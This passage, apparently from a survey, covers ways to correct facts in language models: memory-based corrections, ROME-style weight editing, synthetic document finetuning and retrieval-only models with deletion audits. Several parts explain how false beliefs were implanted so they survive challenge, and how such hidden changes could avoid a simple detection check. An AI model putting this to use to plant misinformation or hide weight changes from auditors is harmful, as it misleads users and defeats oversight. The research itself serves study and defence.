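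The researchers had divided QuaRTz again so that many of the test questions depended on the same facts as the training questions. The experiment therefore shows that a correction can help with other questions about the same fact. How often such questions come up depends on the subject. Weir and colleagues estimated that it would take about 940 example questions to collect facts relevant to 90% of new school science questions, but almost 9,000 for medical exam questions, which often depend on details of particular diseases. A correction about magnetism is therefore more likely to be useful again than one about a rare disease.

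Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also tested TeachMe with eight people from their own institute. They chose 31 OBQA questions on five facts that TeachMe struggled with. Each person corrected it on five questions, which took 19 minutes and between 13 and 14 corrective actions on average. TeachMe's accuracy on the other 26 questions, which the users had not seen, rose from 38% to 55%. Across the eight users, 41 answers changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the researchers had picked topics with a lot of room for improvement.

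Some of the improvement in the simulated OBQA test was luck. The researchers examined 50 of the 74 answers that changed from wrong to right and judged that about three quarters were right for good reasons. That count includes the 20% whose proofs used only a remotely related fact, such as "The mantle is a layer of the Earth" as a reason why a decaying log makes soil richer. In the other 24%, the retrieved fact was irrelevant. For example, TeachMe correctly answered that dunes and castles can be made of the same thing, on the grounds that some birds and some rabbits live in forests.

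The rise from 72.6% to 77.0% is a net gain of only 22 correct answers out of 500. Since 74 answers became right, about 52 must have become wrong.

### Why a stored correction may not change the answer

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues also looked at 50 test questions that TeachMe still got wrong after the simulated corrections.

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed a fact that was in the memory | 54% | The memory contained "A mammal is warm-blooded", but TeachMe chose the toad over the skunk as the warm-blooded animal |
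| The memory did not contain the fact | 24% | Without the fact that sunlight produces heat, TeachMe answered that an ice cube in sunlight will grow |
| The model reasoned badly | 12% | The search found that gravity increases with mass, but TeachMe still answered that the Moon has more gravity than Earth |
| A good proof scored too low | 10% | TeachMe found a good proof that a plant needs xylem to use rainwater, but chose "dirt" |

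Search failures were the most common because BM25 compares words. The question about the skunk doesn't contain the word "mammal", so the sentence about mammals ranked too low. In a separate test on OBQA, the five best matches included the needed fact for only 51% of questions, and the ten best for 58.8%. Better search would help, but it would not make the model follow the sentences it was given.

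Putting a correction in the context makes the model more likely to use it, but the old belief stays in the weights. Forcing a proof to start with the correction guarantees only that TeachMe considers it. The model may still add a false second premise, as it did with the penny, or give a higher score to a proof of another answer. The design also has the model that needs correcting score the corrections, which is a weakness because the model can reject them. In the xylem example, the proof used a true sentence from the memory, that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves, but the model gave this sentence a score of only 0.045, so the proof lost.

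If the system treated every user's sentence as certain, it would stop rejecting true corrections, but it would also accept every mistake a user made.

Irrelevant sentences can do harm too. In the study with real users, TeachMe at first correctly answered that salmon use gills to breathe in water, though a bad proof for penguins scored almost as high. A user then taught it that animals can use magnetic patterns to navigate, which was useful for a different question. When the gills question came up again, the search retrieved this sentence and added it to the context, which changed the scores slightly and led TeachMe to answer penguins. Weir and colleagues also found that irrelevant facts could lower accuracy. Adding 100 random facts to Wikipedia interfered with their system's search for a proof.

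### Systems from 2026

*The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI systems, groups TeachMe with other work that adds a growing memory of user feedback to a language model. Current models know much more elementary science than the model in TeachMe did, so users are now more likely to need to correct facts that have changed or that only they know, such as the time of a meeting.

In *Transfiver*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) argue that a user should be able to edit the same record that the model reads. They used 44 conversation records in which a user gave a fact and later replaced it. When the system only left the old fact out of one prompt, the fact came back on the next turn in 31 cases. When the system marked the old fact as retired in the store, the fact never came back, as the design guarantees. Even then, the three small open models they tested gave the current fact only 66% to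 70% of the time. TeachMe cannot retire a wrong belief this way because the belief is in the model's weights and can affect the answer whenever the search misses the correction.

The wording of a correction also matters. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested systems that process their stored text in advance. If the systems did not rebuild this memory properly after a change, they repeated outdated facts on most test items, even with the correction in the context. They adopted a correction much more often when it named the question it answered. For the museum, a user might write "When does the museum close on Fridays? At nine" instead of just the new hours. However, the systems adopted false corrections worded this way almost as readily.

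Some corrections should be temporary. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a memory system that users can revise in plain language. The system does not permanently store corrections that matter only for the current task, and it stores others with the conditions under which they apply.

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) sets out a rule for when to accept a correction. The system records each belief's source (the model's weights, a retrieved document, an inference or a user) and a confidence score. It accepts a user's correction if its confidence in the old belief is below 0.75 or if its document store supports the new one. Otherwise it keeps the old belief and logs the refusal.

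In a test with a very small model and 60 facts, the system accepted 44% of true corrections to beliefs it held and 15% of false ones. Any user could also overwrite a belief held with low confidence, even if the documents contradicted the user. The rule for accepting corrections depends heavily on confidence scores, which are based on two measures. The probability the model gave to the words of its answer tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. How often the model repeated the same answer when asked again was a better guide.

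## The case for changing facts inside the network's weights

TeachMe has to search for a user's correction at every question and leaves the old belief in the weights, whereas weight editing changes the belief itself. An edited model needs no store of corrections and no search, and its input is only the question. It can also use a fact that a search would have missed. For example, if a visitor asks for ideas for a Friday evening without mentioning museums, a search that compares words may not fetch the museum's new hours, but a model that has learned them could still suggest a visit.

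A fact may also be more stable in a model's weights than in its context. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave models false facts in both ways. When challenged, models given a fact only in their instructions often stopped affirming it, while models trained on documents about it usually continued to affirm it.

Retraining a model from scratch is far too expensive for a single correction, and further training on the new facts alone can make a model lose much of its earlier knowledge. Some researchers therefore try to find and change only the weights that matter for one fact. Others still train the whole model but choose the training data more carefully.

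### Finding where a fact is stored

The best-known method of the first kind is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Like other language models, it passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention part that moves information between words and a feed-forward part that works on each word separately.

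To find out which parts of the model recall a fact, the researchers ran it three times on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but put back a single internal state from the first run. If "Seattle" became likely again, that state carried information needed for the prediction.

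Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same position, restoring a feed-forward part's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward parts of the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers carries those facts to the end of the sentence.

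### How ROME writes a new fact

ROME treats one of these feed-forward parts as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and its value is another list that carries facts about that subject. Multiplying a matrix W, a grid of weights, by the key k gives the value Wk. An edit replaces W with a new matrix W′ that sends k to a new value v and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

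Suppose the edit is to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first runs the model on short random openings followed by "Space Needle", and averages the activity inside the layer at the last token of the name. That average is k. It then searches for an output of the layer that would make the model answer "Paris", which becomes v. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower. Neither step alters any weights. The last step does:

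W′ = W + L(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where L = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the value the editor wants and the value the layer now gives. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, so C measures how heavily those keys use each direction. The researchers estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column into a row, so the denominator is a single number and L is a column. Multiplying L by the row (C⁻¹k)ᵀ gives a rank-one matrix of the same shape as W, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row.

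Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk plus L times (C⁻¹k)ᵀk. The second term equals v − Wk, so the result is v, as intended. For any other key x, the value changes by v − Wk multiplied by (C⁻¹k)ᵀx / (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, so the edit also changes the values of keys that overlap with k.

A small example has keys and values of two numbers each. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged, and let k = (1, 1) and v = (3, 1). Then:

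- The gap v − Wk is (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).
- The bottom of the fraction is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, so L = (1, 0).
- The added matrix is [[1, 1], [0, 0]], written row by row, so W′ = [[2, 1], [0, 1]].

The new matrix sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), as intended, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged because that key is at right angles to k. But it also sends (1, 0) to (2, 0), which was not intended. If (1, 0) stood for another Seattle landmark, the edit would have changed what the model retrieves about it.

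ROME uses the matrix C to shift an edit's side effects from frequently used keys to rarely used ones. Suppose the layer already uses the key (1, 0) four times and the key (0, 1) once, so that C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]]. The formula then gives W′ = [[1.4, 1.6], [0, 1]]. The output for the frequently used key (1, 0) changes by 0.4 instead of 1, while the output for the rarely used key (0, 1) changes by 1.6 instead of 1. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, which leaves much more room for keys that barely overlap.

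### How well single edits work

Meng and colleagues built a test called CounterFact from 21,919 false statements, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". For each one, they checked the statement itself, rewordings of it, and neighbouring facts that should stay the same, such as the fields of other physicists. They compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, with fine-tuning that limits how far each weight can move, and with MEND, which uses a second network to predict the weight changes. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements:

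| Method | New answer beats old | Also after rewording | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Limited fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Only ROME did well on all three, though the scoring was lenient. An edit counted as a success if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would have given a third answer.

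In text written after the edit about Pierre Curie, the model carried the change over to related statements but made up the details. It described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister and, in another passage, as the inventor of the first vaccine. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model recalls about the Space Needle does not change what it recalls when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark, so that needs a second edit. Meng and colleagues intended ROME mainly as a tool for studying how models store facts.

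A single edit can even ruin a model. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, reproduced a failure that earlier researchers had traced to the denominator of ROME's fraction. When the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt, the denominator is very small, so L becomes very large. Editing GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, about 50 times higher. Changing Germany's capital to Paris caused no such damage, because "Germany" came in the middle of the prompt.

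Benz and colleagues also found signs that an edited fact doesn't work like an original one. The unedited model completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the first sign of that answer appeared at layer 39. After an edit changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the leading candidate by layer 24. If the edit had only replaced one stored fact with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is one case in an old model, but it suggests that ROME makes an answer emerge at an earlier layer than it normally would.

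### Making thousands of edits

Meng and colleagues followed ROME with MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once. ROME requires the new value to be reproduced exactly, whereas MEMIT searches for the best compromise between the new facts and the old ones and spreads the changes over several layers.

AlphaEdit protects existing knowledge more strictly by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of existing keys. In the small example, protecting (1, 0) would give W′ = [[1, 2], [0, 1]]. This still sends (1, 1) to (3, 1), and (1, 0) no longer moves at all. As a result, (0, 1) moves by 2. In a real layer, the existing keys have at least small components in nearly every direction, so AlphaEdit instead restricts changes to directions where those components are close to zero.

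Facts keep changing after the first batch of edits, and each new batch can undo earlier edits or push the model further from its original state. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that keep working over long sequences of edits, including two that made 20,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in 200 batches. These editors share a step in which they record, for every edit, the activity entering the layer and the direction its output should move, then rescale both using a running average and spread from all the edits so far. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed this step.

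With the step in place, later edits in a sequence worked better when the editor had already made the earlier ones. Ma and colleagues explain this surprising result by showing that early edits improve the running estimates, which keeps later changes to the weights small and nearly at right angles to one another. The changes therefore interfere less, just as the edit to (1, 1) left (1, −1) unaffected. Their proof assumes that the quantities being estimated drift more and more slowly, which they could check only indirectly. Their editor, StableEdit, begins with practice edits to improve the estimates.

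Very large batches of edits remain difficult. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT and similar methods get much worse as edits accumulate, especially beyond tens of thousands. The paper's alternative, MeG, leaves the original weights alone and adds one neuron whose weights change with each question. One network judges whether the question concerns an edited fact. If it does, another generates the neuron's weights. MeG scored better than the other methods tested at every size from 1,024 to 10,000 edits. But because it has to recognize which questions concern an edited fact, it loses part of the advantage of editing weights, which is that no search is needed.

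Wan and colleagues also criticize the usual test of locality, which checks whether an edited model still answers a set of unrelated questions correctly. The original models often get fewer than 30% of these right, so an edit could change many of the wrong answers without lowering the score. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues question more broadly whether checking a model's output under particular prompts can show that its memory has really changed.

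### Training on documents that treat a fact as true

*Synthetic document finetuning* continues a model's training on thousands of generated documents that all treat a chosen statement as true. Training determines which weights change, with no attempt to find where a fact is stored.

In Slocum and colleagues' version, the process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the statement is true. One of their false statements was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The description supplies background and consequences that a single sentence would leave open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity followed a different law. A language model then proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and ideas for each type. It writes the documents and revises them once. The main experiments used 40,000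 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 per fact to generate.

Training on these documents alone made the model bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. A model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this by mixing in 40,000 ordinary web documents and putting a short tag at the start of each synthetic one. The model then learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag, while treating the implanted fact as true even without the tag. It still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model.

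The researchers changed one feature of the documents at a time to see which features mattered. Documents worked better when they agreed with the description and stated the fact clearly and directly. Their realism and the apparent authority of the people and institutions in them mattered much less. Variety had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved the model's use of the fact in related problems. A model could learn the baking temperature from paraphrases of the description, but it needed many kinds of document to apply that temperature elsewhere. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more.

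The researchers put a warning at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the least plausible facts. When asked, the models could identify the documents as untrustworthy, yet training on them still changed the models' answers. A plausible but mistaken correction would therefore probably be as easy to train into a model as a true one.

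Researchers have used the same kind of training for more than single facts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the specification that describes how they should behave. This affected which values the models learned from later training.

### How deeply a model believes an implanted fact

Slocum and colleagues compared synthetic documents with AlphaEdit and with prompting, that is, stating the fact in the instructions before a conversation. For prompting, they used the best of 20 persuasive sets of instructions written by a model. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others were false claims about earlier events or subtle technical errors, such as Roman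 concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible included an inverse cube law of gravity.

The first test was whether models used the implanted facts in other tasks. For the cake temperature, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another was to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Prompting and synthetic documents both usually led models to use the implanted fact, even several steps away from the original statement. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one detail or consequence of a fact without producing a coherent belief.

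The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method is meant for short claims that link a subject to an object. The researchers had to break each detailed story into many such claims, and long phrases in those claims blurred the representations that AlphaEdit edits. Making more edits per claim did not consistently improve the results. A museum's closing time is much closer to the kind of fact AlphaEdit was designed to change.

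Prompting failed when the researchers challenged the models. In 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that it had passed by 52% to 48%, then told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model trained on synthetic documents answered that the amendment had passed. The prompted model and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered that voters had defeated it.

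The results were similar when another model argued against the fact over four turns. Models trained on synthetic documents usually defended it, sometimes with details from the documents, while prompted models often gave way. Even when the researchers had a smaller reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, it switched sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models believed the implanted facts as strongly as smaller ones, or more so. However, all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may be better at questioning what they have learned.

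Even the synthetic documents produced only partial belief in the least plausible facts. A model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a passage that stated it.

The researchers also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true statements from false ones on general knowledge. On the implanted facts, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original as false, whether the facts were implanted by prompting or with synthetic documents. Since prompted models abandoned the same facts so easily, passing this probe is weak evidence of belief.

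A harder test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained new probes to separate the false facts from true statements, and tested each probe on a fact it hadn't seen. The probes caught most of the false facts, whichever method had implanted them. The exceptions were plausible events implanted with synthetic documents, namely all of those set after the training data ended and three of the five set earlier. Even when a probe catches a fact, that does not prove the model disbelieves it. The probes may have picked up on the wording of the documents, which described their claims as surprising much more often than ordinary web text does.

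A model may also be role-playing a belief rather than holding it, and the post *How Can You Tell If You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish the two. Slocum and colleagues tried to separate them by asking questions where a false answer would cause real harm. On these questions, a model instructed to pretend gave far fewer false answers than models trained on synthetic documents, at least for false events and subtle technical errors. This suggests that the trained models were doing more than pretending, but the post warns that models may role-play harmful beliefs too.

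These beliefs held up against argument, but they weakened substantially when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. A search result supporting the false fact also led the original model to believe it. A correction made this way may therefore not survive an outdated web page that contradicts it. However, all 24 implanted facts were false, and a true correction would conflict less with the rest of what the model knows.

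### What happens to inspection

The museum's staff cannot read a weight edit as a sentence. The change in the small example was [[1, 1], [0, 0]], and a real edit is a much larger grid of numbers that is no easier to interpret. Synthetic documents are readable, but the model no longer uses them, so editing one afterwards does not change its answers.

The staff could log every edit they meant to make, but the log wouldn't show whether the model still gives the new answer or whether its answer about Sunday hours changed too. To find out, they would have to question the model, and its answers can depend on the task, as the gravity example shows.

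Looking inside the model is not yet a reliable substitute. Benz and colleagues used the noise-and-restore method from the ROME study to find where GPT-2 XL stored the location of the Eiffel Tower. The method identified layers 16, 12 and 20 for three wordings of the same fact. Someone using it to choose which layer to edit could therefore pick a different one for each wording.

People can also hide changes in the weights. Meng and colleagues warned that someone could use direct editing to insert misinformation. Slocum and colleagues found that they could often detect changes in models trained on synthetic documents by simply asking the models whether they had any surprising beliefs. They think this worked because the documents had presented their claims as surprising, so someone who wanted to hide a change could defeat the check by leaving out that description.

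## The case for training models to look facts up instead of memorising them

TeachMe and weight editing both start from a model that has already memorized its facts. A correction kept in a store can then conflict with the copy of the fact in the weights. Some researchers therefore want to train models that never memorize such facts. The model would learn how language works and when to look something up, and the facts would stay in a database that people can edit.

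### A forerunner from 2020

*Facts as Experts* (Verga, Sun and colleagues, 2020) connected a language model to a memory of 1.54 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. Each fact linked a subject to an object through a relation, as in "Charles Darwin, born in, United Kingdom". For each question, the model picked the subject and relation that fitted best and combined the objects stored under them with its own guess.

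Adding facts worked fairly well. Verga and colleagues kept certain facts out of both the training text and the memory, then put them into the memory without retraining the model. Accuracy on a set of trivia questions rose from 38.7% to 48.0%. Overwriting facts was harder. When they replaced the answers to all the test questions with plausible false ones and changed the memory to match, the model gave the new answer only 30% of the time. They blamed the knowledge in the model's weights, which conflicted with the replacement facts but not with the added ones. They left deleting facts to later research.

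### Leaving the facts out of training

In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the second copy from forming. They call their models Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs).

The first step was to extract facts from the training text. GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample of documents, and a second model helped filter out poor markings. A third model, trained on the cleaned sample, then marked the facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value.

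The markings also put lookup calls into the text itself. A training sentence about Napoleon then reads roughly like this:

> Napoleon was born on (look up: Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769) August 15, 1769.

The last change was to the loss, the total penalty for badly predicted tokens that training tries to reduce. Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out of it:

Loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

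Here p is the probability that the model gives token xₜ after reading the tokens before it. The multiplier mₜ is 0 for the looked-up value and the marker that closes the call, and 1 for everything else. Suppose the model gives a token of the date inside the call a probability of 1%. In ordinary training, this would add about 4.6 to the loss, and training would adjust the weights to make that token more likely. In an LMLM, it adds nothing. The date after the call does count towards the loss, but the model can copy it from the context, so training does little to store it in the weights.

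In use, the model writes normally until it needs to look something up, when it writes a marker followed by a subject and a relation. A search program compares these with the database entries by meaning, so "Napoleon, Birthday" can find "Napoleon, Birth Date". The program inserts the value of the closest entry, or "unknown" if no entry is similar enough, and the model continues writing. This makes a failed lookup visible, whereas an ordinary model with retrieval may answer from its weights without any sign that the search failed.

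The weights still have to store some knowledge. The first version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), distinguishes common knowledge, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother, from specific knowledge, such as her name. Only specific knowledge belongs in the database.

### Accuracy, language and deletion

Zhao and colleagues compared the largest LMLM trained from scratch, which had 382 million parameters, with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. On FactScore, which measures the share of facts in generated biographies that a trusted source supports, the ordinary model scored 14.0% and the LMLM 31.9%. Llama 2 7B, with about 18 times as many parameters, scored 34.0%. On questions about rarely viewed subjects, lookups raised accuracy from 22.7% to 50.8%.

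Most of this gain came from facts that are hard to memorize. In a smaller model, moving only the hardest half of the facts to the database raised FactScore from 10.1% to 26.1%, and moving all of them raised it to 30.6%. Being able to correct the model also requires moving the easy facts, because an ordinary model memorizes those most readily.

Lookups did not noticeably harm language ability. The LMLM averaged 37.8% on five tests of language understanding, and the ordinary model averaged 37.7%. But random guessing would score 30.7%, so these tests might not reveal much damage in models this small.

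The researchers tested deletion on TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to look up the answers, then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference between this model and one that had never seen the deleted data (p = 0.31, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as a difference). Performance on other questions did not fall. NPO, which removes facts through further training, also passed the test, but it lowered the model's overall usefulness score from 0.60 to 0.45.

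TOFU uses fictional authors, so the model had no earlier memory of them. An existing model taught to look up real facts would still have the copies it had already memorised, so getting the full benefit requires training a new model from the start.

Even then, the separation is incomplete. With the database switched off, the 382-million-parameter LMLM still completed 38.5% of factual sentences correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of the correct completions were probably guesses. For example, one sentence needed only the occupation of an Indian man born in 1968. Others may be facts that the marking step missed, which stayed in the training text as ordinary words.

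The method also takes more computation. Marking the text took about 1.5 times as much as training the ordinary model, and training the LMLM took another 1.7 times as much. The LMLM took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary model to generate each token.

### Searching without a written query

An LMLM has to express each query as a subject and a relation. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction. The model writes only a marker where it needs a fact, and the search uses the model's internal state at that point, a list of numbers that reflects the text so far. Each database entry has a similar list as its key and a short piece of text from a document, such as "American silent comedy film", as its value. The entry also keeps a link to that document.

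To train the search, the researchers generated a question for each marked fact. Training moved the model's internal state at the fact closer to its state for the matching question and further from its states for other questions. They again left the looked-up text out of the loss.

Feldman and colleagues also rebuilt the original LMLM with better data, so that they could compare models of the same size trained on Wikipedia. These are the results with 360 million parameters:

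| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM | Co-LMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 7.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |
| PopQA (rarely viewed subjects) | 16.2% | 26.6% | 46.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified (deliberately hard questions) | 0.3% | 5.6% | 21.2% |
| T-REx (completing factual sentences) | 46.3% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| FactScore (biographies) | 10.0% | 22.9% | 34.2% |

A version of Co-LMLM that was also trained on general web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That test is meant to measure what models know without looking anything up, so the comparison shows how much a database can help a tiny model. The web-trained version scored 55.1% on language understanding, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary model. Co-LMLM also passed the TOFU deletion test.

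Ordinary retrieval is still a strong alternative. With four Wikipedia passages in its context, a standard model of the same size beat the web-trained Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (52.2% to 36.9%) and T-REx (86.7% to 54.5%), though it did worse on the other two question sets. The case for LMLMs therefore depends more on control over the facts than on accuracy.

An analysis of 100 PopQA questions gives some encouraging evidence of that control. Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. In 32 cases it fetched the wrong text, and in 12 it never looked up the right thing. When asked who wrote *Rage*, for example, it fetched Bob Woodward, who wrote a different book with the same title. In only one case, it fetched the right answer but failed to use it.

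### Entries or sentences

An LMLM entry is easy to change or delete. When the museum's Friday hours change, its staff can search for the museum, find the entry for its Friday closing time and replace the value.

Finding every version of the fact takes more work. The database that Zhao and colleagues built has 8.5 million different relation names, or one for about every six entries. "Friday closing time" and "Friday hours" could easily be separate entries, and if the staff update only one, the other could still supply the old time.

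Entries also have no natural place for conditions. "The museum is open until nine on Fridays, except in August or during private events" is a single sentence. Storing it as entries would require a separate closing time for August, and the exception for private events would have to be written into the value as text or left out. A rule such as "Anyone round and big is blue" fits even less well, because it applies to anyone who meets two conditions rather than to a named subject.

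A sentence can hold all of this, but it takes more care to edit. Staff who change the closing time have to decide whether the exceptions still apply and look for other sentences that state or imply the old hours. The model also has to work out the answer from the sentence, whereas an LMLM can often copy the value.

Co-LMLM's entries can hold longer pieces of text, but they are harder to find. The value for a closing time might be only "5 p.m.", and the key is a list of numbers, so an editor has to open the source document to see what the entry is about. Each document that mentions the closing time can add its own copy. Wikipedia alone produced about 240 million entries. To add a fact, someone has to mark it in a text and run the model to compute its key. Feldman and colleagues leave open how to update these keys if further training changes the model.

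### Does deleting an entry delete the fact?

TOFU gives one result for a whole set of deletions, so it cannot show why a particular answer survives. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested deletions one fact at a time, using the LMLM with 382 million parameters. They asked each question with the database in three states:

- **FULL:** the fact is in the database and lookups work.
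- **DEL-ON:** the fact is gone, including versions under other names, but lookups still work.
- **DEL-OFF:** the fact is gone and lookups are off.

They then calculated two numbers for each fact f:

- *Parametric leakage*, L(f), is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer in DEL-OFF, and 0 otherwise. The answer must then have come from the weights.
- *Retrieval-mediated correctness*, R(f), is 1 if the model gives the deleted answer in DEL-ON but not in DEL-OFF, and 0 otherwise. Something still in the database must then have helped.

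The audit covered the database released with the LMLM and twelve small ones, four each about countries, politicians and sports. For each subject, the researchers built a plain version, one that stored facts under alternative names, one with similar entries but different answers, and one with decoys that had the same answer. They tested 2,038 facts, each with six wordings of the question, for a total of 12,228 deletions.

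| Database | Exact answers before deletion | Deleted facts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM database | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Plain | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Similar entries, different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Decoys with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

Average leakage was only 0.11%, so nearly all the surviving answers came through other database entries. For example, one deleted entry gave Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. The decoy database also had an entry for "Government of United States", with the relation "Seat of Government" and the value "Washington, D.C.". The deletion procedure did not remove it because its subject and relation were different. When the model looked up the capital, the search returned this entry as the closest match, and the model still answered "Washington, D.C."

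Deleting an entry can also lead the model to give a wrong answer based on a similar one. In another database, the closest remaining entry gave the largest city of the United States, so the model named New York City as the capital. Someone checking only that the old answer had disappeared would have counted this deletion as a success.

The audit's search settings made such errors more likely because the search returned the closest entry even when none was similar enough. A stricter search would have returned "unknown". Raeesi and Roed suggest deleting all entries within a certain similarity of the target, or storing alternative names as pointers to a single record. Deleting by similarity could remove facts that should stay, such as the country's largest city. Using pointers would miss the seat of government unless someone recognized it as the same fact.

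The model's modest accuracy before deletion also affects the results. In three of the twelve custom databases, the model got almost nothing right even with every fact in place, so there was little to delete. One of them was the decoy database about politicians, which lowered the average to 13.6%. In the decoy database about countries, 23% to 46% of deleted facts survived, depending on the wording of the question.

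The leakage figure may also be too low, because it counts only exact matches and so misses a correct answer inside a longer sentence. With lookups off, the model often wrote extra words around its answer. For one set of unfinished sentences about countries, no output matched exactly, but the outputs contained on average 18% of the words in the correct answers, though some of these may have been common words.

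### Would it work in much larger models?

The LMLMs trained from scratch all had fewer than 400 million parameters, and there are reasons to expect more leakage in larger ones. Feldman and colleagues note that models recall more facts as they grow. Their marking system missed 19 of 723 facts in one check, and missed facts stay in the training text, where a larger model could memorize more of them. A larger model might also be better at working out a deleted fact from related ones.

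It is also unclear how well a large model would reason with so few facts in its weights. RoBERTa could apply the rule that mammals have belly buttons to whales because its weights already stored the fact that a whale is a mammal. An LMLM might have to look that fact up. Zhao and colleagues trained a small LMLM to answer questions through a chain of lookups, and it gave the correct new answer 69.6% of the time after they edited the database. But they supplied the benchmark's own database of correct facts. In a database extracted from ordinary text, one missing or badly named entry could break the chain.

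## Does the answer depend on the sentences shown?

Deleting a database entry and asking the question again shows whether an LMLM needed that entry. Researchers can test a system that answers from sentences in the same way. Suppose a system answers that the museum is open at seven on Friday and shows the sentence with the Friday hours. There are three possibilities:

- The system worked out the answer from that sentence alone and had no other information about the museum.
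- The sentence was in the context, but the model may have ignored it and answered from its weights or from some other cue.
- The model settled on an answer and then wrote the sentence as a justification.

The user sees a sentence and an answer in each case, but the answer is guaranteed to depend on the sentence only if the system works from that sentence alone. A correct answer doesn't prove this dependence either. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues judged that only about three quarters of TeachMe's newly correct answers were right for good reasons.

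### Deleting one sentence at a time

Clark and colleagues tested RuleTaker on 5,904 true statements by deleting each sentence of the accompanying theory in turn and having the model judge the statement again. The theories had about 19 sentences each, which made 113,978 trials. In 20,746 of these, the deleted sentence was necessary for the proof, so the answer should have changed from true to false.

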